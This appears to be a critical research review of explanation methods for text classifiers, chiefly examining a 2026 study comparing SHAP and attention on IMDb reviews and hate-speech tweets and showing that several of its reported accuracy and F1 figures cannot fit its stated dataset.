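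On same-period AG News texts, tokens selected by DeepLIFT had a sufficiency ratio of 0.93, worse than chance, while tokens selected by gradient times input had a ratio of 1.32. Yet FRESH reached an F1 score of 86.7 with DeepLIFT's tokens and only 81.5 with those from gradient times input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, with or without a gap in time. This conclusion may go too far, because FRESH trains a new classifier, which can learn to use words that the original one ignored. FRESH measures how informative the selected words are, which is not quite the same as faithfulness.

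### What this means for SHAP

GradientSHAP did no better than randomly chosen tokens. Its comprehensiveness ratio averaged 1.02 over the six datasets in the training period and 0.99 in the latest period. In the two later periods, its sufficiency ratio never exceeded 1.00 and fell as low as 0.81. The passage of time can hardly explain these poor results, because the method had no clear advantage over chance even in the training period.

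These results do not contradict masking-based SHAP's good scores in earlier tests, such as the ratios of 2.9 to 8.2 in Eggen and colleagues' experiments, because GradientSHAP does not mask tokens and can give very different results for the same model. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares many explanation methods. On one of its faithfulness metrics, GradientSHAP scored 0.066 and masking-based KernelSHAP scored 0.979 for the same text classifier, and the gap was about as wide for another text classifier.

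LIME's poor results are more worrying for masking-based SHAP, because LIME works much like KernelSHAP. LIME was among the best methods in the removal tests of DeYoung and colleagues and of Zhou and Shah, but here it was close to chance on most datasets, even in the training period. Using too few altered copies of each text would have this effect, and masking-based SHAP could fail for the same reason on long texts.

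No transfer test from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply masking-based SHAP to text classifiers, though three recent studies come close. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), KernelSHAP had consistently better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than random tokens, but the domain stayed the same. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) runs removal tests on KernelSHAP after cutting attention layers out of language models, which changes the model rather than the texts. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) uses SHAP with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT to study how stable explanations are under controlled changes to the input, a much narrower shift than a change of domain.

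Outside text classification, *LAMDA* (2025) compares KernelSHAP rankings for Android malware detectors from one month to the next and finds large changes in the 100 most important features. The explanations could still be faithful, because a detector may use different features when the malware changes.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a shift can damage explanations. In a small artificial network, the explanations became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from familiar ones. But the explainer had been trained on the network's activations for those familiar inputs. SHAP has no trained component that could go out of date in this way, so any loss of faithfulness in a new domain would have to come from its masked texts, its sampling or the classifier's response to the masked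 texts.

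## SHAP and attention compared on film reviews and hate speech

In a study published in July 2026, Firmawan and Darnoto applied masking-based SHAP and attention to four fine-tuned encoders, using film reviews and tweets. They conclude that SHAP is more faithful than attention in every setting, and that explanations become less faithful and less consistent when the domain changes. The film-review results support the conclusion about SHAP, but the conclusion about domain change does not follow from the figures. Several of the hate-speech figures also contradict the study's description of its dataset.

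### Two copies of each model

Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa separately on each dataset. They used 25,000 IMDb reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and 19,826 hate-speech tweets for training and 4,957 for testing. All models had the same learning rate and batch size. The IMDb models trained for three epochs on texts of up to 512 tokens, and the hate-speech models for four epochs on texts of up to 128 tokens. Firmawan and Darnoto kept the version of each model with the best F1 score on validation data. They don't say where the validation data came from, and the training and test sets already make up each full dataset. If they validated on the test set, the reported accuracies are slightly too high.

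In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected the tweets by searching Twitter for terms from a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech. At least three paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. *HateCheck* (2020), which introduces a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, gives the counts as 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 other tweets.

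Firmawan and Darnoto merged the offensive and other non-hateful tweets into one class, "not hate", leaving 5.8% of tweets in the hateful class. More than four fifths of the "not hate" tweets are offensive, and many contain slurs or swear words. The classifier therefore has to separate hate speech from other offensive language.

To compute SHAP scores, Firmawan and Darnoto passed each model's probabilities to shap.Explainer, with the model's tokenizer as the masker. With this setup, shap.Explainer normally runs the Partition explainer. They do not report a limit on the number of model runs, though a limit could produce many tied scores in long reviews. For attention scores, they averaged the [CLS] row of the last layer over heads.

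They also don't say whether they dropped [CLS] and [SEP] from the attention ranking. BERT can give [SEP] a lot of attention, and masking it removes no word, so keeping it would take up one of the top places in the ranking and lower attention's removal score. They don't specify whether they ranked SHAP values by absolute size or from most positive to most negative.

The removal test used 200 randomly chosen texts from each test set. Firmawan and Darnoto replaced the top one, three or five tokens with the mask token and averaged the absolute change in the model's confidence.

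### SHAP's lead over attention

The table gives these averages in percentage points. The last two columns, calculated here, divide SHAP's score by attention's.

| Dataset and model | SHAP, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Attention, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Ratio, k = 1 | Ratio, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: BERT | 18.4 | 31.2 | 42.7 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 28.4 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| IMDb: RoBERTa | 21.3 | 35.8 | 47.1 | 13.2 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
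| IMDb: DistilBERT | 16.9 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 10.8 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| IMDb: DeBERTa | 22.8 | 37.6 | 49.3 | 14.1 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Hate speech: BERT | 14.2 | 24.1 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 21.3 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Hate speech: RoBERTa | 16.8 | 27.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 16.2 | 23.5 | 1.79 | 1.59 |
| Hate speech: DistilBERT | 12.6 | 21.5 | 30.2 | 7.9 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| Hate speech: DeBERTa | 18.1 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 1.77 | 1.59 |

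SHAP scores higher than attention in all 24 comparisons, by a factor of 1.48 to 1.79. Firmawan and Darnoto argue that SHAP does better because it measures changes in the prediction directly, whereas attention may pick out prominent words that have little influence. This is reasonable, but SHAP also benefits from masking tokens in much the same way as the test does.

The study gives no error margins, but we can calculate upper limits for some of them. A change in confidence cannot exceed 100 points, so an average of 42.7 points has a standard deviation of at most √(0.427 × 0.573), or 49.5 points, and a standard error over 200 texts of at most 3.5 points. Attention's average of 28.4 has a standard error of at most 3.2. If the two averages are independent, SHAP's lead of 14.3 points has a standard error of at most 4.7, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain it. Some leads at k = 1 are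 less certain. For BERT on hate speech, the lead is 5.5 points, with a standard error of up to 3.2.

Firmawan and Darnoto also observe that SHAP's lead over attention grows with *k* and infer that SHAP captures broader sets of informative tokens. For BERT on IMDb, it grows from 7.1 points at k = 1 to 14.3 at k = 5. But SHAP's relative advantage is largest for the first token it picks, and the ratio of its score to attention's falls from k = 1 to k = 5 for every model on both datasets. The fourth and fifth tokens add 11.5 points to SHAP's score and 8.6 to attention's, a ratio of only 1.34.

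### Lower scores on hate speech

Both methods score lower on hate speech than on IMDb in every case, SHAP by 19% to 25% and attention by 23% to 29%. Firmawan and Darnoto had predicted this and take it to mean that explanations are less faithful on informal text. They suggest that the evidence in a tweet is spread over slang, implied meanings and context, so removing a few tokens has less effect.

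In all twelve combinations of model and *k*, SHAP's lead over attention is larger on hate speech tweets than on IMDb when measured as a ratio, but smaller when measured in points. For BERT at *k* = 5, the ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.59 while the difference falls from 14.3 to 12.5 points. For BERT at *k* = 1, the ratio rises only slightly, from 1.628 to 1.632.

A random baseline would be far more informative, but the study has none. Suppose that masking five random tokens changed BERT's confidence by 5 points on reviews and 12 on tweets. The ratio of SHAP's score to the random baseline would then fall from 8.5 on reviews to 2.8 on tweets. If the random baseline were instead 12 points on reviews and 5 on tweets, the ratio would rise from 3.6 to 6.8. The published scores are compatible with either case, so they cannot show whether SHAP became more or less faithful.

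Text length makes the lower scores on tweets more puzzling. Masking five tokens removes about 24% of an average tweet but only 2% of an average review, so we would expect predictions on tweets to change more, other things being equal. One possible explanation is the spread of evidence that Firmawan and Darnoto propose.

The hate-speech dataset is also imbalanced. A random sample of 200 tweets contains only 11 or 12 hateful ones on average, so the hate-speech scores mostly concern tweets that are not hateful. A classifier trained on such data may answer "not hate" with high confidence whenever a tweet contains no evidence of hate. Masking words in a harmless tweet would then do little to change the prediction, so removal scores would be low even for a perfectly faithful explanation. IMDb has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a classifier trained on it has no majority class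 to default to.

The task and the style of the texts also change, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to any one difference. The comparison is not a transfer test, so it does not measure how well explanations hold up on unfamiliar text.

### Rankings of the bridge sentences

Firmawan and Darnoto gave both copies of each model 50 neutral sentences of 6 to 14 tokens, which they call "bridge sentences". The sentences express mild opinions but avoid clear sentiment, hateful language and words typical of either dataset. The table shows the average Spearman correlations, from highest to lowest.

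| Model | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa | 0.55 | 0.36 |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. The method section defines the correlation as agreement between SHAP's and attention's rankings of a sentence, calculated separately for each copy of the model. But such a correlation gives one value for the pair of methods, so SHAP and attention cannot have separate values. Separate values make sense only if each method's ranking for the IMDb copy is compared with its ranking for the hate-speech copy. That would measure consistency across domains, which fits how Firmawan and Darnoto discuss the results, for example when they write that DistilBERT has the highest "SHAP consistency".

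The column headings may also be wrong. The definition in the method section would produce eight values, one for each model on each dataset, and the table contains eight. If the columns were IMDb and hate speech, BERT's agreement between SHAP and attention would be 0.61 on IMDb and 0.44 on hate speech. However, the discussion treats the columns as SHAP and attention throughout and explains why SHAP's values are higher. Such high agreement would also be unusual, given the low correlations that Neely and colleagues found between attention and other methods on DistilBERT.

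Firmawan and Darnoto state in the abstract that SHAP and attention agreed less under domain shift, which is one of the study's main claims. To support it, they would need to report SHAP–attention correlations for both copies of each model. If the table shows consistency across domains, they report none.

### What consistency can show

On this reading, SHAP ranks tokens more consistently than attention across the two copies of every model. Sampling noise from using only 50 sentences probably does not explain the gaps of 0.17 to 0.19 in all four models, though it could explain the differences of 0.03 between neighbouring models. For unrelated rankings of ten tokens, a single correlation has a standard deviation of 0.33, so an average over 50 sentences has a standard error of about 0.05.

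The Partition explainer may account for part of the gap. It groups a sentence's tokens the same way for both copies, because the grouping comes from the masker, not the model. When tokens interact, this shared grouping can make the two sets of scores rank tokens more similarly. Estimating the scores from random token orders would show how large this effect is.

If Firmawan and Darnoto ranked SHAP values with their signs included, the correlation would also depend on which classes they matched. In a two-class model, the SHAP values for one class are the negatives of those for the other, so explaining the other class reverses the ranking. The classes of two sentiment classifiers correspond clearly, but between a sentiment classifier and a hate-speech classifier, "negative" could correspond to "hate" or to "not hate". Switching from one to the other would turn a correlation of 0.61 into −0.61.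 Ranking by absolute value avoids this problem, and attention scores don't have it because they are the same for every class.

Firmawan and Darnoto treat high consistency as a sign that an explanation is stable and trustworthy. But the two copies perform different tasks, and if they rely on different words, a faithful method should rank the words differently for each. In "This situation seems difficult to understand", the word "difficult" may matter to a sentiment classifier and hardly at all to a hate-speech classifier. A method that ignored the model and ranked words by length would have a perfect consistency of 1.00. Attention's lower consistency could therefore mean that it is noisier than SHAP, or that it responds more to what each copy has learned.

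The neutral wording of the bridge sentences makes these explanations harder to tell apart. *HateCheck* reports that a BERT model fine-tuned on the same tweets with the same two labels wrongly classified as hateful 79% of neutral statements that mentioned a protected group, so the names of such groups evidently influence the model strongly. Sentences without such cues don't show how the explanations behave when the input contains words that strongly affect the classifier's output. The token rankings for these sentences may instead depend on small differences in nearly constant outputs.

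Without same-domain correlations for comparison, we also can't tell whether 0.61 or 0.44 is low. Chance in training can have a large effect on which tokens rank highest. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares pairs of classifiers that differ only in their random starting parameters and agree on the vast majority of predictions. Their top-ranked 25% of tokens can overlap about as much as those of a trained classifier and an untrained one.

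*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows how the missing control could be run. It takes ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights and calculates the Spearman correlation between one method's rankings for each pair of models. Firmawan and Darnoto could have fine-tuned several copies of a model on each dataset, then compared consistency within a dataset with consistency between the two.

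### The most accurate model is the least consistent

DeBERTa has the highest accuracy on both datasets, 95.6% on IMDb and 91.3% on hate speech, but the lowest consistency for both SHAP and attention. DistilBERT is the least accurate, at 91.3% and 85.1%, and the most consistent. BERT and RoBERTa fall between them, and the more accurate of the two is again less consistent. Firmawan and Darnoto suggest that larger models use more cues specific to their training domain, which improves their predictions but makes their token rankings change more between domains. They conclude that users cannot infer the quality of a model's explanations from its accuracy.

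The general advice is sound, but four models are very little evidence for a trend. Even if accuracy and consistency were unrelated, their rankings would be exactly reversed by chance one time in 24. Attention and SHAP rank the models in the same order, but this is not independent confirmation because both come from the same eight fine-tuned copies. Each copy was also trained with only one seed, so retraining alone might swap neighbouring models, which differ by only 0.03 in SHAP consistency.

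The four models differ in size and architecture as well as accuracy. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters in 6 layers, while DeBERTa has 184 million parameters, 12 layers and a different form of attention. The proposed explanation also fits a more favourable view of DeBERTa. If DeBERTa learns more that is specific to each task, its explanations should differ more between the two copies, so a faithful method would show low consistency.

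In the removal test, DeBERTa ranks first instead of last, with the highest score in every column on both datasets, followed by RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT. Firmawan and Darnoto suggest that richer representations help identify the relevant tokens. The ranking could also arise because more accurate models may be more confident, so they can lose more confidence when any token is removed. The models also split words differently, so masking five tokens does not always remove the same amount of text. Dividing each model's score by its own random baseline would largely correct for both differences.

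### Accuracy figures that do not fit the dataset

According to Firmawan and Darnoto, 5.8% of the tweets are hateful, and the test set has the same proportion. It should therefore contain 286 hateful tweets and 4,671 others. Labeling every tweet "not hate" would give an accuracy of 4,671 / 4,957 = 94.2%. All four models are less accurate than this, ranging from 85.1% to 91.3%.

This alone is not a contradiction, because a model that always answers "not hate" detects no hate speech, and a developer may accept many false alarms to catch more of it. The BERT model in *HateCheck* also has an accuracy below 94.2%, because its training gave more weight to the hateful class. Firmawan and Darnoto mention no such weighting.

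The F1 scores are a more serious problem. The study reports macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for one class is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" is the number of texts in the class that the model classifies correctly. With two classes, "errors" is the total number of mistakes, because every mistake is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other. BERT's accuracy of 87.4% means about 625 mistakes. The highest macro F1 results if BERT finds all 286 hateful tweets and every mistake is a false alarm:

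F1 for "hate" = 572 / (572 + 625) = 0.478

F1 for "not hate" = 8,092 / (8,092 + 625) = 0.928

macro F1 = (0.478 + 0.928) / 2 = 0.703

If BERT missed one more hateful tweet but raised one fewer false alarm, its F1 on hateful tweets would fall by more than its F1 on other tweets would rise. Its macro F1, the average of the two, therefore cannot exceed about 0.70, but the reported value is 0.859.

*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) provides another comparison. Firmawan and Darnoto cite it as a precedent for merging the labels, although Mozafari and colleagues kept all three classes on this dataset. Merging the offensive and other tweets in their published table of predictions gives the values below. The highest possible macro F1 follows from each accuracy as it does for BERT.

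| Classifier | Accuracy | Highest possible macro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, Firmawan and Darnoto | 85.1% | 0.68 | 0.834 |
| BERT, Firmawan and Darnoto | 87.4% | 0.70 | 0.859 |
| RoBERTa, Firmawan and Darnoto | 89.7% | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| DeBERTa, Firmawan and Darnoto | 91.3% | 0.76 | 0.898 |
| BERT in *HateCheck* | 91.5% | 0.76 | 0.708 |
| BERT with a convolutional network, Mozafari and colleagues | 94.6% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
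| Always "not hate" | 94.2% | 0.82 | 0.49 |

All four of Firmawan and Darnoto's models exceed the limit by at least 0.13, while the two earlier classifiers are below it. A different way of averaging does not explain the excess. Weighting the two F1 scores by class size must put BERT's result between about 0.88 and 0.90, and pooling all predictions makes it equal to the accuracy, 0.874.

The study may have used other labels, because its table of misclassified tweets lists the wrong answers as "Neutral", which is not one of its two classes. If Firmawan and Darnoto had merged hateful with offensive tweets instead, the smaller class would make up 16.8% of the data, but BERT's macro F1 could still be no higher than 0.82. With all three original classes, a macro F1 of 0.859 would require an F1 score above 0.9 for hate speech. The published precision and recall of Davidson and colleagues' best model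 give 0.51 for that class, and the predictions of Mozafari and colleagues give 0.39.

The reported figures would fit a test set with at least about 27% of tweets in the smaller class. Firmawan and Darnoto may have balanced the data without mentioning it, but this is a guess, and it conflicts with their reported training and test counts, which add up to the full dataset.

### Removal scores and the missing hateful tweets

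The removal scores on hate speech are also surprisingly high for a test set with so few hateful tweets. With 286 hateful tweets and 625 mistakes, BERT labelled at most 18.4% of the tweets hateful. Even if masking five tokens changed its confidence on every one of these by the full 100 points, they would contribute only 18.4 points to SHAP's average of 33.8. BERT's confidence on the other 81.6% of tweets would have to change by an average of 19 points to supply the remaining 15.4.

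By the same calculation, masking five tokens would have to move DeBERTa's output an average of 30 points towards "hate" on tweets that it labelled "not hate". This could happen if DeBERTa responds erratically to masked tweets, or if it relies on certain words to classify language as offensive but not hateful. If its responses are erratic, masking random tokens might produce similar changes, and a high removal score would be weak evidence that SHAP is faithful. Both the removal scores and the F1 scores would be less surprising if the sample contained many more hateful tweets.

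The problem affects every result that depends on the hate-speech copies. These include the correlations on the bridge sentences, because each comparison pairs a hate-speech classifier with another model. SHAP may well have outscored attention on the classifiers Firmawan and Darnoto tested, since they compared both methods on the same model, texts and masks. But those classifiers cannot safely be described as hate-speech detectors with the stated accuracy and training data.

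The IMDb figures are much more consistent. Macro-averaged recall must equal accuracy when two classes are equally large, but the reported recall is 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than accuracy for each model. Most of this mismatch disappears if the reported recall covers only positive reviews. SHAP's lead over last-layer attention on IMDb also agrees with the results of Eggen and colleagues, who found the same order with a different BERT classifier, attention averaged over all layers and a random baseline. This lead is the study's best-supported result, although its size is uncertain because details about special tokens are missing.

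The qualitative results add little to this. In one review, SHAP highlighted "poorly written" and "unsatisfying", while attention highlighted "movie" and "was". In one tweet, SHAP highlighted "go back" and "nobody wants". SHAP's choices look sensible, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Firmawan and Darnoto also read 150 misclassified texts from each dataset and found that many had more evenly spread SHAP and attention scores, but they report no measure of spread and no comparison with correctly classified texts.

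The study's materials would easily settle most of the open questions. A table of correct and incorrect predictions would show which labels and class sizes the hate-speech results come from, and the code would show what the bridge-sentence correlations compare. Firmawan and Darnoto promised to release their code on acceptance and refer to a supplement with all 50 bridge sentences. The journal's page for the article had neither on 22 July 2026, the day after publication, and no code, supplement or correction appears to have been published since.
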